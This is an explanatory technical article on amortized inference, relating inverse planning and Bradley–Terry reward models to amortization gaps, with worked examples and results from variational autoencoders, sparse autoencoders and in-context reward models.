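# Amortization error in reward models and learned inference of human intent

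## How can a goal be inferred from what a person does or prefers?

Inverse planning means inferring a person's goal from their actions. An observer assumes the person was planning to reach a goal and asks which goal would best explain what they did. A reward model does a related job in artificial intelligence. It is a neural network that developers train on human judgements to score how good an answer or an action is, and they use those scores to train chatbots and other systems to do what people want. Both methods estimate what people want from evidence about them, and an exact estimate can take a great deal of computation. A common shortcut is amortized inference, which trains one network on many cases and then uses it to make an estimate for each new case in a single pass. Sharing one network across cases loses some accuracy, and that loss is the amortization error.

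### Bayes' rule over goals

A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do. An observer has the actions and wants the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, liken the relation to that between computer graphics, which makes an image from a scene, and vision, which recovers the scene from the image. To run planning backwards they use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

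P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last factor, the prior, is the probability of the goal before the person moved. The factor before it, the likelihood, is how probable these actions would be if the person had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior.

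The likelihood depends on a model of how people act. If the model assumed that people always take the best action, a single mistake would rule out a person's true goal. The usual alternative is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose actions with probability proportional to exp(β × value). The value of an action is how well it serves the goal, and β is how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one reason for this formula. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. Boltzmann rationality is then the assumption that adds least to that knowledge (the maximum entropy distribution), and a wider margin means a lower β. This argument shows that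 the assumption is modest, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way, and a wrong β produces errors of its own.

Suppose a person standing on a street takes one step east. The café is to the east and the library to the west. A step towards the goal is worth 1, a step away from it is worth 0, and β = 2. If the person wants the café, the probability of the step is

exp(2 × 1) / (exp(2 × 1) + exp(2 × 0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88.

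If the person wants the library, the probability of a step east is 1 / 8.39 = 0.12. With even priors, the posterior for the café is therefore 0.88. If the observer knows that this person goes to the café only one day in five, the café's prior is 0.2. The café then gets 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176 and the library gets 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.095, so the posterior for the café is 0.65. One step east has made the café the more likely goal, though still an uncertain one. A second step east would raise its posterior to 0.93.

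People's guesses about goals look much like this calculation. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, stopped each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. The best inverse-planning model allowed the dot to change its goal along the way. With a best-fitting β of 2.0, its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings across 99 animations. Participants also considered what the dot had not done. When a wall had a gap in it and the dot went around the wall anyway, they rated the goal straight through the gap as less likely.

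The 0.97 is weaker evidence for inverse planning than it looks, because a crude rule that used only the dot's latest step reached 0.96. The two differed mainly on a small set of animations in which the latest step fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier path could distinguish them. On those animations, people did use the whole path, as inverse planning predicts. The case for inverse planning as an account of human judgement depends heavily on those trials, and on mazes where every possible goal was marked with a letter.

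### Why the exact answer is expensive

The café example gave the values, 1 and 0, but in a real town we would have to compute them. The value of a step depends on where the person can go next and how well they continue, so computing it requires solving a whole planning problem. A different goal gives different values, which requires solving another planning problem.

Inferring a goal is trivial when there are only two candidates, but not when the unknown is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state or action. Such a function might represent that a person likes coffee, dislikes hills, and will walk an extra block for shade. Recovering a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and the Bayesian version aims to find a posterior over the infinitely many possible functions. Except in special cases, no formula gives that posterior, so the classic method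 uses sampling. It proposes a reward function, solves the resulting planning problem, checks how well the resulting values explain the behaviour, keeps or discards the proposal, and repeats. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in complicated environments a single planning step can take hours of training, and the sampler needs thousands of them. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still treat Boltzmann rationality as the standard likelihood and describe repeated planning as a "notorious obstacle".

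Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how computing time grows with the number of squares in very small grid worlds. The classic sampler took 0.86 seconds on 9 squares, 9 seconds on 36 and 246 seconds on 144 for each effective sample (the equivalent of one independent draw from the posterior). Sixteen times as many squares therefore took nearly 290 times as long.

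The same researchers found a way around part of this problem. Their sampler proposes the values of actions first, then calculates the reward from them. This takes little computation because the reward for a step is its value minus the discounted value of the best continuation. The time on 144 squares fell to 0.77 seconds. But the method still has to draw thousands of samples, and it took between 2 and 19 hours on three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The resulting posterior is for one set of demonstrations, so the method has to be run again for a new person with different aims.

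### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most people who use a chatbot never demonstrate the ideal answer. They can, however, look at two answers and pick the better one. Jeon and colleagues show that one formula covers both kinds of evidence if every piece of feedback counts as a choice from a set of options. Someone who demonstrates a route has implicitly chosen it from all the routes they could have taken, and someone who compares two answers has chosen from a set of two. Even switching a robot off fits, since the person could have left it running. With only two options, A and B, Boltzmann rationality reduces to

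P(A preferred to B) = exp(β r_A) / (exp(β r_A) + exp(β r_B)) = σ(β (r_A − r_B)),

where r is the reward of each option and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

When β is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and the scale of the rewards takes over β's role. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the same model by giving every item a hidden "strength" p and assuming that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as exp(r) gives the formula above. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from an economic model in which a chooser perceives each option's reward with some random noise added and takes whichever looks larger. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. A reward difference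 of 2 gives a preference probability of 0.88, by the same arithmetic as the step towards the café.

To train a reward model, developers collect prompts, each with two answers and a person's choice between them. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt is a request for help in replying to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests acknowledging the delay and explaining it politely, and the rejected one amounts to telling the professor to deal with it. The network takes in a prompt x and an answer y and puts out one number, r(x, y). For each comparison the Bradley–Terry loss is

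loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) ),

and training adjusts the network's weights to make the average loss small. When the network scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13. When it has them the wrong way round by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and the push on the two scores is about seven times as strong.

The loss depends only on differences in score, so adding 5 to every answer's score leaves it unchanged, and the absolute level of a reward has no meaning until somebody fixes a reference point. The procedure also produces a single best-fitting reward function, with no posterior around it. As Jeon and colleagues note, the full Bayesian update is often intractable, and much of the field instead uses the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

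*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip. One network learned reward scores that fit those choices, while another, the policy, learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to act in ways that the first network scored highly. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference between two options grows. Real raters sometimes slip however obvious the answer, so the experimenters added a 10% chance that the rater responds at random.

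Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the same recipe to language models. A model that has already learned to predict text first trains on example answers written by people or by a stronger model. Developers then fit a reward model to comparisons and freeze it. In the last stage the language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty holds it close to where it started. If λ is the weight of the penalty and π₀ the starting model, the ideal end point is

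π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / λ ),

so each answer becomes more or less probable according to its reward. Papers in this field, Zeng and colleagues among them, often write β for the penalty weight. It has nothing to do with the β that measures how reliably a person chooses.

A popular variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, class both versions as inverse reinforcement learning because both infer people's underlying objectives from their feedback.

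### Working each case out, or training a network to answer

An observer who infers goals exactly has to solve a new planning problem for every candidate goal each time someone walks down a new street. The alternative is to collect or simulate many walks whose goals are known, and train a network to take a map and a few steps and output a probability for each goal. Given one step east on the street with the café, a well-trained network outputs something close to 0.88 without computing the value of any step. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and the trained network is reused for every later case.

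Gershman and Goodman (2014) argued in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* that human reasoning, unlike most inference algorithms, is not "memoryless". They found that people answered a hard question faster, and more in line with their earlier answer, after an easier question contained in it. In machine learning, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) did the computation upfront in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* so that a wide range of later queries would be quick. The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced the same year, does this with a neural network, the encoder, that infers the hidden causes of each piece of data in one pass.

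Systems that learn from people are hard to train without a network that can score behavior quickly. Christiano and colleagues used a learned reward because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and asking a person to judge all of it would be prohibitively expensive. A language model in training also needs a score for every answer it tries, which a network can produce in a single pass.

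Amortized inference can be less accurate on an individual case than a separate computation for that case, because one set of weights has to serve every person and every input. For example, suppose the network's inputs include the fact that the passer-by goes to the café one day in five. The exact posterior is 0.65, but the network might return 0.75 because its weights must also fit thousands of other walkers.

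## What is the amortization gap, and how large has it been when measured?

If the exact posterior for the café is 0.65 and a trained network returns 0.75, there is a standard way to measure the error. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) used that measure to separate the error that arises because an encoder can give only certain kinds of answer from the error that arises because it uses the same weights for every input. The paper calls the second the amortization gap.

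### From Bayes' rule to two gaps

Let x be the evidence about one person and z the hidden thing to infer, such as a goal or a taste. The model of behaviour supplies the joint probability p(x, z), which is the prior times the likelihood. The exact posterior is p(z | x) = p(x, z) / p(x). The hard part is usually p(x), the total probability of the evidence over all possible goals. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

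log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z | x),

which holds for every value of z. It therefore holds on average too, if we draw z from any distribution q. Subtracting and adding log q(z) inside that average splits the right-hand side in two:

log p(x) = E_q[ log p(x, z) − log q(z) ] + E_q[ log q(z) − log p(z | x) ].

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from the exact posterior, written KL(q ‖ p(z | x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The first average therefore never exceeds log p(x), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), written L[q]. The ELBO contains only p(x, z) and q, so sampling from q is enough to estimate it, even when the exact posterior is unknown.

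On the street with the café, the total probability of a step east is 0.1762 + 0.0954 = 0.2716, and its natural logarithm is −1.303. The network's answer of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ELBO of

0.75 × log(0.1762 / 0.75) + 0.25 × log(0.0954 / 0.25) = −1.327.

The shortfall is 0.024 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

That network could return any probability for the café. Most encoders have less freedom. A typical one outputs a mean and a variance for each hidden variable, so its answer is always a set of independent bell curves, whatever shape the exact posterior has. Let q* be the best answer of the permitted kind for this particular x, and q the answer that the encoder gives. Adding and subtracting L[q*] yields the decomposition:

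log p(x) − L[q] = ( log p(x) − L[q*] ) + ( L[q*] − L[q] ).

The first bracket is the approximation gap and the second is the amortization gap. In KL divergences they are

approximation gap = KL(q* ‖ p(z | x)),

amortization gap = KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − KL(q* ‖ p(z | x)).

All of the café network's 0.024 nats is amortization gap, because the network could have given the exact answer. If a posterior had two separate peaks and the encoder could output only one bell curve, there would also be an approximation gap, which training could not remove.

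Every term here depends on x, so each input has its own gap, and published figures are averages over a sample of inputs. Every term also depends on the model p. If people do not behave as p predicts, both gaps can be zero while the inferred goal is wrong.

### One weight for two kinds of user

Suppose a recipe app has to estimate how much each user likes spicy food. Across users, this taste follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Users answer questions about dishes, and each answer equals the user's taste plus random noise with variance 4. Half the users answer one question and half answer sixteen. For a user whose n answers average ȳ, Bayes' rule gives a bell curve with

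mean = n / (n + 4) × ȳ and variance = 4 / (n + 4).

With one answer, the weight on the average of the user's answers is 0.2, because a single noisy answer is weak evidence and the estimate should stay close to the typical user. The weight rises to 0.8 with sixteen answers.

Suppose an encoder multiplies every user's average answer by the same weight. If developers train it to minimize squared error, the best weight is the covariance between taste and average answer, which is 1, divided by the mean square of the average answer. That mean square is 1 + 4 = 5 for users with one answer and 1 + 4/16 = 1.25 for users with sixteen, or 3.125 overall. The encoder learns a weight of 1 / 3.125 = 0.32, which is too large for users with one answer and too small for users with sixteen. A user whose only answer is 5 gets an estimate of 1.6, but the exact posterior mean is 1.0. A user whose sixteen answers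 average 2 gets an estimate of 0.64, but the exact posterior mean is 1.6.

To express these errors as gaps, suppose the encoder reports the right variance for each user and only the mean is off. The KL divergence between two bell curves with the same variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance. The expected gaps are then

one answer: (0.32 − 0.2)² × 5 / (2 × 0.8) = 0.045 nats,

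sixteen answers: (0.32 − 0.8)² × 1.25 / (2 × 0.2) = 0.72 nats.

The approximation gap is zero for everyone because the exact posterior is a bell curve and the encoder can output bell curves. The amortization gap averages 0.38 nats, which is not typical of either group.

By the same formula, the square root of twice the gap in nats is the typical distance between the estimate and the exact posterior mean, measured in posterior standard deviations. That distance is 0.3 for users with one answer and 1.2 for users with sixteen, so the estimates are worse, relative to what the evidence would support, for the users who gave more answers.

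The training objective affects how the error is distributed across people. The ELBO penalizes an error of a given size more when the posterior is narrow, so training on it instead of squared error raises the weight to 0.5.

| | One answer | Sixteen answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Gap with a weight of 0.32 (squared error) | 0.045 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Gap with a weight of 0.5 (ELBO) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

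The average gap falls by about a quarter, but the gap for users with one answer is now more than six times as large.

### Why a shared encoder falls short

In the recipe app, the gap comes entirely from limited capacity, and an encoder that could compute n / (n + 4) would have no gap. But an encoder with plenty of capacity may still give poor answers because training stopped early or settled on bad weights. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026), a study of statistical models in which each individual has their own parameters, separates these two causes. It uses "amortization gap" only for the shortfall of the best encoder that the architecture allows, and "optimization gap" for the remaining distance between that encoder and the trained one. The definition that Cremer and colleagues use covers both, since it compares the trained encoder with the best answer for the input. So you can't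 tell from a measured gap alone whether a bigger network or a longer training run would help.

An encoder can also do well on the inputs it trained on and badly on new ones. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) accepts that a weak encoder widens the gap on training data, but argues that an over-expressive one generalizes worse and that restricting capacity guards against overfitting. For a system that serves the public, the gap on new inputs is the one that matters, because most users were never in the training data.

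### Evidence the encoder does not receive

So far the encoder and the exact posterior have had the same evidence. In models of sequences, however, designers often give the encoder only past observations, even though later ones also bear on the hidden state. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, call the resulting loss the conditioning gap. A larger network or a richer family of distributions doesn't help, because the encoder must still give the same output for sequences that differ only in the withheld observations.

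A sensible answer under those conditions would be a mixture, the average of all the posteriors that the missing evidence might have led to. Training on the ELBO produces something else. Bayer and colleagues derive the optimum as

q(z) ∝ exp( E[ log p(z | all the evidence) ] ),

where the expectation runs over the missing evidence. This is a weighted product of the possible posteriors. A mixture leaves some probability on any value that one of the posteriors favours, whereas in a product a single posterior that is close to zero somewhere can veto that value. The product can end up sharply peaked at a point between the posteriors that none of them supports.

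In the recipe app example, suppose the encoder receives a user's average answer but not the number of answers behind it, and the average is 2. The chance that it comes from a single answer is then 0.62. The posterior has mean 0.4 and variance 0.8 if there was one answer, and mean 1.6 and variance 0.2 if there were sixteen. Mixing the two in proportion to their probabilities gives a mean of 0.85 and a variance of 0.91. An encoder of unlimited capacity, trained on the ELBO to output a bell curve, would give a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 0.38. It is overconfident, and it leans towards the less likely case because the ELBO penalizes departures from the narrower posterior more heavily.

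Withholding evidence from the encoder does no harm when that evidence would not have changed the answer, for instance when the current observation already reveals the whole state. Bayer and colleagues suspect this is why several earlier studies saw little benefit from giving the encoder all the evidence, and they chose data sets without that property. On images of handwritten digits, read one row at a time from the top, the ELBO was −98.99 nats when the encoder received only the rows so far and −88.45 when it received the whole image. Some of this 10.5-nat difference reflects a worse generative model, because each encoder was trained with its own generative model, and the one trained with the partly informed encoder generated some digits too often and others too rarely. Full evidence also helped on recordings of drone flights, but on motorway traffic an encoder given a preview of the first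 seven observations scored slightly better on test data than one given the full day.

An encoder can also receive all the evidence and then discard some of it. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) analyses networks that estimate an unknown function from a few observed points. These networks convert each point into a list of features, average the lists, and infer everything from the average. The paper compares them with a Gaussian process, a model of functions whose exact posterior has a formula. In the simplest case, observations at positions 0.10 and 0.90 produce the same average as observations at 0.45 and 0.55. The exact posterior variance is 0.30 for the widely spaced pair and 0.94 for the clustered pair, but the network must give both pairs the same variance.

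Young proves that this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of observations n grows. Averaging products of features instead of the features themselves makes it shrink as 1/n². In calculations with an idealized encoder, the gap was tiny. It fell from 0.0082 nats at 50 observations to 0.0014 at 500 with ordinary averaging, and from 0.0016 to 0.000028 with products. A trained network also had a different flaw. Its uncertainty varied with the observed values, whereas the uncertainty of a Gaussian process depends only on where the observations lie. This unwanted variation stayed at about the same level from 5 observations to 1,000.

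### When the gap can vanish

*Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) gives two conditions for one shared encoder to match answers optimized separately for every data point. A function must exist that maps each input to its best answer, so identical inputs must never need different answers. The network must also be expressive enough to represent that function.

They prove that such a function exists for what they call simple hierarchical models, in which each data point has its own hidden variable and data points are linked only through shared parameters. The recipe app is an example, with a separate taste for each user and the same rules for how tastes produce answers. The function exists even if the shared parameters have to be inferred from everybody's data, because other people's data then shift every estimate through the same parameters.

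Margossian and Blei analyze a model in which each observation is the sum of a shared unknown level, a multiple of its own hidden variable, and noise. The best estimate of a hidden variable is proportional to the difference between its observation and the average of all observations. An encoder with three learned numbers (a slope, an intercept and a variance) can therefore match the result of optimizing separately for each data point, regardless of the number of data points. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, it did so in about a tenth of the time.

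Conversely, outside this class of models, there is in general no function from a data point to its best answer. Sometimes a little more input can restore one. In one of their examples, each hidden variable depends on the previous observation. An encoder given only the current observation kept a gap even with a fairly large network, while a small network given both observations closed it.

The gap is harder to close in a hidden Markov model, where the hidden state changes over time and each observation bears differently on each state. Margossian and Blei show that an encoder that receives only part of the sequence can't in general reach the optimum, however large it is. Goals that change along the way have this structure. The best inverse-planning model of how people judged a moving dot's goals let the dot switch goals, so an encoder that guessed the current goal from the dot's last few steps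 would usually leave a gap.

Fairly small networks closed the gap in cases where it can close in theory. With 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images (small pictures of clothing), an encoder with 64 units in each hidden layer reached the same ELBO as optimizing separately for each image, and took about a quarter less time. In another test, however, some runs had not converged after 20,000 steps, depending on the random starting weights. These results apply only to the data the encoder was trained on, and Margossian and Blei leave its accuracy on new data as an open question.

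### The first measurements

Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder trains an encoder and a decoder together on the ELBO, where the decoder is a network that generates images from hidden variables. They used models with 50 hidden variables and three data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST, and 3-bit CIFAR (simplified colour photographs).

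The experimenters needed L[q], L[q*] and log p(x) for each image. They computed L[q] from the encoder's output. To find q*, they optimized a new distribution for each image, starting from the prior and adjusting the parameters until the average ELBO stopped improving. This is slow, so they used 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and only 100 from CIFAR. They couldn't calculate log p(x) exactly, so they ran two sampling methods that produce lower bounds on it and took the higher result. From checks on simulated data, they estimated that the more elaborate method was accurate to within 0.1 nats for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and within 1 nat for CIFAR.

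Errors in estimating log p(x) cannot affect the amortization gap, because the gap doesn't involve log p(x). If the search for q* stopped short of the optimum, the real gap is larger than reported.

They trained models with two kinds of encoder. One could output only independent bell curves. The other passed its bell curves through a normalizing flow, a series of learned transformations that can bend them into more complicated shapes. The average gaps on training images, in nats, were as follows:

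| Data set | Permitted answers | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Independent bell curves | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | Flexible shapes | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Independent bell curves | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible shapes | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Independent bell curves | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Flexible shapes | 1.60 | 42.12 |

The amortization and approximation gaps were about equal on digits. On photographs, the amortization gap was 2.5 times the approximation gap with bell curves and 26 times with flexible shapes. The rule from the recipe app gives a rough estimate of how far off the encoder was. If the whole amortization gap came from misplaced means, with the error spread evenly over the 50 hidden variables, the bell-curve encoder would be off by about 0.2 posterior standard deviations per variable on digits and 1.2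 on photographs.

The approximation gaps are small partly because the decoder trained alongside the encoder. A decoder can learn to generate images whose posteriors suit the encoder, and *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) describes it as absorbing the encoder's limitations. Cremer and colleagues found evidence of this on MNIST. For a model trained with flexible shapes, the best independent bell curves fell 24.6 nats short of log p(x), compared with 1.43 nats for the model trained with bell curves. If an inverse planner's model of behaviour is fixed in advance, training can't adjust it to make its posteriors easier to approximate, so the approximation gap could be a larger share of the error than it was for these images.

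As expected, encoders with more capacity had smaller amortization gaps. Increasing each hidden layer from 200 to 500 units reduced the bell-curve encoder's gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. In a more extreme test, the experimenters kept a trained MNIST decoder fixed and gave it new encoders with no hidden layers. The linear bell-curve encoder had an amortization gap of 43.2 nats.

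Adding a flow to the linear encoder cut the amortization gap by 30 nats, to 12.9. A flow is meant to widen the range of distributions the encoder can produce, but the approximation gap fell by only 1.5 nats. The flow's extra layers had compensated for the encoder's lack of hidden layers. Cremer and colleagues point out that improvements other researchers attributed to richer families of distributions may have come from smaller amortization errors.

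Those figures all come from images that the encoders had trained on. The researchers also tracked both gaps during training, using 100 training images and 100 held-out images from Fashion-MNIST. The approximation gap was about the same on both sets, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder did, especially when the encoder was larger. By the end of training, the model with the larger encoder and the model with a flow gave held-out images about the same probability, but the larger encoder's ELBO on those images was clearly lower. The larger encoder had become worse at inference on new images, even though the model behind it was about as good.

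### Measurements in sparse autoencoders

Many recent measurements come from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a language model's internal activity represents. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder, usually a single layer, picks the features in one pass. Researchers can instead search for the best combination for each pattern separately, using the same dictionary. They also call the difference between the two results an amortization gap, though they usually measure it as lost accuracy rather than in nats. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines the gap this way and notes that it is zero only when the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

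O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the standard encoder is too limited to avoid an amortization gap, even where a search could recover the features exactly. Suppose 16 possible features are compressed into 8 measurements. The encoder's single layer can only scale and add those 8 numbers before its final nonlinear step, so its 16 outputs can't vary independently enough to match every sparse combination of features. In simulations of that size with the correct dictionary supplied, an encoder with an extra hidden layer recovered the features with a correlation nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder's, and search did better than both.

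The extra layer also helped on activity from GPT-2, an early language model. In an automated test of how well short explanations predict when a feature is active, the encoder with the extra layer had a median score of 0.83, while the standard encoder and a method that searched separately for every input both scored about 0.6. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the search method's low score to poor tuning, so the experiment supports using a stronger encoder more than it supports abandoning amortization.

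Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, made a cleaner comparison by freezing each dictionary and changing only whether an encoder or a search chose the features. The score was the share of the language model's predictive performance that remained when reconstructed activity replaced the original. On two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, search raised this share by between 0.003 and 0.118. The gain was largest for the most compressed dictionaries, where one score rose from 0.608 to 0.726, and almost zero for small conventional ones. The encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second and the search about 13,000, so the search took roughly 140 times as long.

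The same experiments show that an amortization error can be mistaken for a flaw in the dictionary. On Llama, a conventional dictionary outscored a compressed one of the same size by 0.060 when encoders chose the features, but the difference fell to 0.007 when search chose them for both. Most of the original difference therefore came from the compressed dictionary's weaker encoder.

Conversely, error in the model can be mistaken for an amortization gap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known concepts, using combinations of concepts that were missing from the training data. The autoencoders did poorly, and more training data did not fix it. Search with the correct dictionary reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, which makes the failure look like a very large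 amortization gap. But replacing only the encoder with search, while keeping the autoencoder's own dictionary, barely improved recovery of the concepts. Many entries in the learned dictionary pointed in the wrong directions. In the decomposition, most of the error was in p, the model relative to which both gaps are defined, so even q*, the best answer for each input, was based on the wrong model.

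## In what sense is a reward model an amortized inverse planner?

Whether a reward model can have an amortization gap depends on what its network takes in and what it infers. Systems that learn what people want fall into four groups:

| System | The network takes in | The network puts out | Adapting to a new person takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A prompt and an answer | One score | Further training |
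| Variational method fitted to one dataset | A state or an action | A distribution over the reward there | A new fit |
| Reward model that reads a person's evidence | That person's choices or behaviour | A reward, or a distribution over it | One pass |
| Language model that guesses intent | A prompt or a conversation | An answer | One pass, if the model infers intent at all |

Only reward models that read a person's evidence clearly meet the strict definition of amortized inference about people.

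### One reward function for everybody

A standard reward model takes only a prompt and an answer as input. All the evidence about people is in the comparisons used to train it. Training estimates the reward function from the whole dataset, and the trained weights are that estimate. Developers make this inference once, so no encoder turns one person's evidence into a posterior, and there is no q and q* to compare. The scores may still be wrong because the data were scarce or the model of the raters was false, but neither error is an amortization gap.

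Showing an ordinary reward model a person's choices after training doesn't turn it into an encoder. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) placed example comparisons before the prompt for two such models. They tested the models on RM-Bench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two answers in chat, safety, code and mathematics. Going from no examples to 64 lowered one model's accuracy from 70.2% to 67.8% and the other's from 68.2% to 64.9%.

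"Inverse planner" is also a loose description, because a rater who compares two finished answers isn't planning. The reward model only has to account for a single choice, and training it doesn't require solving a planning problem. Sun and van der Schaar do treat writing the answer as a planning problem, in which each action adds a word or part of a word, the next state is known exactly, and only the reward is missing.

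A reward model can still be called an amortized inverse planner in a looser sense, because writing a prompt is also an action. A careful judge could read the prompt, list what the person might want, and weigh each answer against each possibility. A reward model returns a score without those steps. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, uses "amortized" in this broad sense, for systems that learn a mapping from inputs to solutions instead of searching for a solution each time.

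Suppose 80% of the people who send a certain prompt want a short answer and 20% want a long one. The short answer is worth 2 more than the long one to the first group and 2 less to the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two groups choose the short answer with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, so the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73.

With enough data, a reward model learns a score difference of log(0.73 / 0.27) = 0.99. The difference depends on the share of askers who want each thing, although nobody listed the possible intents. A prompt that mentioned being in a hurry would have changed that split, and therefore the score difference.

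A sceptic can reply that this is only an analogy. Amortized inference approximates a specified posterior, and here nobody has specified the possible intents, their prior probabilities, or how likely a person with each intent is to write this prompt. If the term still applies, then a network that labels photographs of cats amortizes the judgement of the people who labelled its training data, and almost any trained network would qualify. The objection is correct about measurement, because nobody can calculate a gap in nats for a scalar reward model without a reference posterior.

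*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian description of a language model can be useful even when the model only roughly fits it, and the same argument can be made for reward models. The description also suggests a test. If the error comes from compressing a case-by-case judgement into one pass, spending more computation on each prompt should reduce it without any change to the training data, but if it comes from unrepresentative raters or a false model of their choices, extra computation should do little. A positive result would show only that more computation helps, which is weaker than measuring an amortization gap as Cremer and colleagues define it.

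### Networks that share something else

Some methods do use a variational encoder, but share it across states instead of people. Examples are AVRIL, introduced by Chan and van der Schaar, and *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several types of feedback. On the street with the café, such a network would take a location as input and output a distribution over the reward for being there. It replaces separate parameters for each location, so it can have an amortization gap across locations. The network is trained on the walker's behaviour but never takes it as input, so it has to be fitted again for a second walker with different aims.

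In other work, the shared network produces behaviour and the reward comes from elsewhere. *BRAIN* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) starts from an already learned reward function. It treats the original language model as a prior over answers, turns the reward into the probability that an answer is good, and uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior over good answers. Sampling from that posterior by generating answers and rejecting the poor ones takes a lot of computation, so *BRAIN* trains a language model to imitate the posterior. This amortizes the search for a good answer. The trained model could imitate the posterior perfectly and still serve people badly if the reward were wrong.

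*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) likewise trains one language model to write for several audiences, but fits a separate reward to each. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) trains a network to predict what someone with given perceptual noise and costs would decide, which makes the likelihood fast to compute. Researchers then use conventional Bayesian methods to infer the noise and costs separately for each dataset, so they amortize only the forward problem, not the inverse one.

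### Reading a standard from example choices

A reward model is amortized in the strict sense when it uses evidence about someone to estimate what they want, without updating its weights. Supervised Reward Inference does this from behaviour, and Variational Preference Learning does it from comparisons. Hong and colleagues' Variational In-Context Reward Modeling (ICRM) is the clearest case.

ICRM takes in N demonstrations, followed by a new prompt and a candidate answer. Each demonstration consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and together they convey a standard of judgement. The unknown z is the probability that answer A beats answer B by that standard. The network represents its uncertainty about z as a Beta distribution with mean μ and concentration τ.

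For each answer the network puts out two numbers, a utility score u and a confidence score s. They combine as

μ = σ(u_A − u_B),

τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1,

where softplus(s) = log(1 + exp(s)) is always positive. The mean is the Bradley–Terry probability, with utility as the reward, so a difference of 2 in utility gives 0.88 as before. The confidence scores determine the spread. When both are 0, τ is 2.4 and the standard deviation of z is 0.18. If they rise until τ is 20, the standard deviation falls to 0.07 and the mean stays at 0.88.

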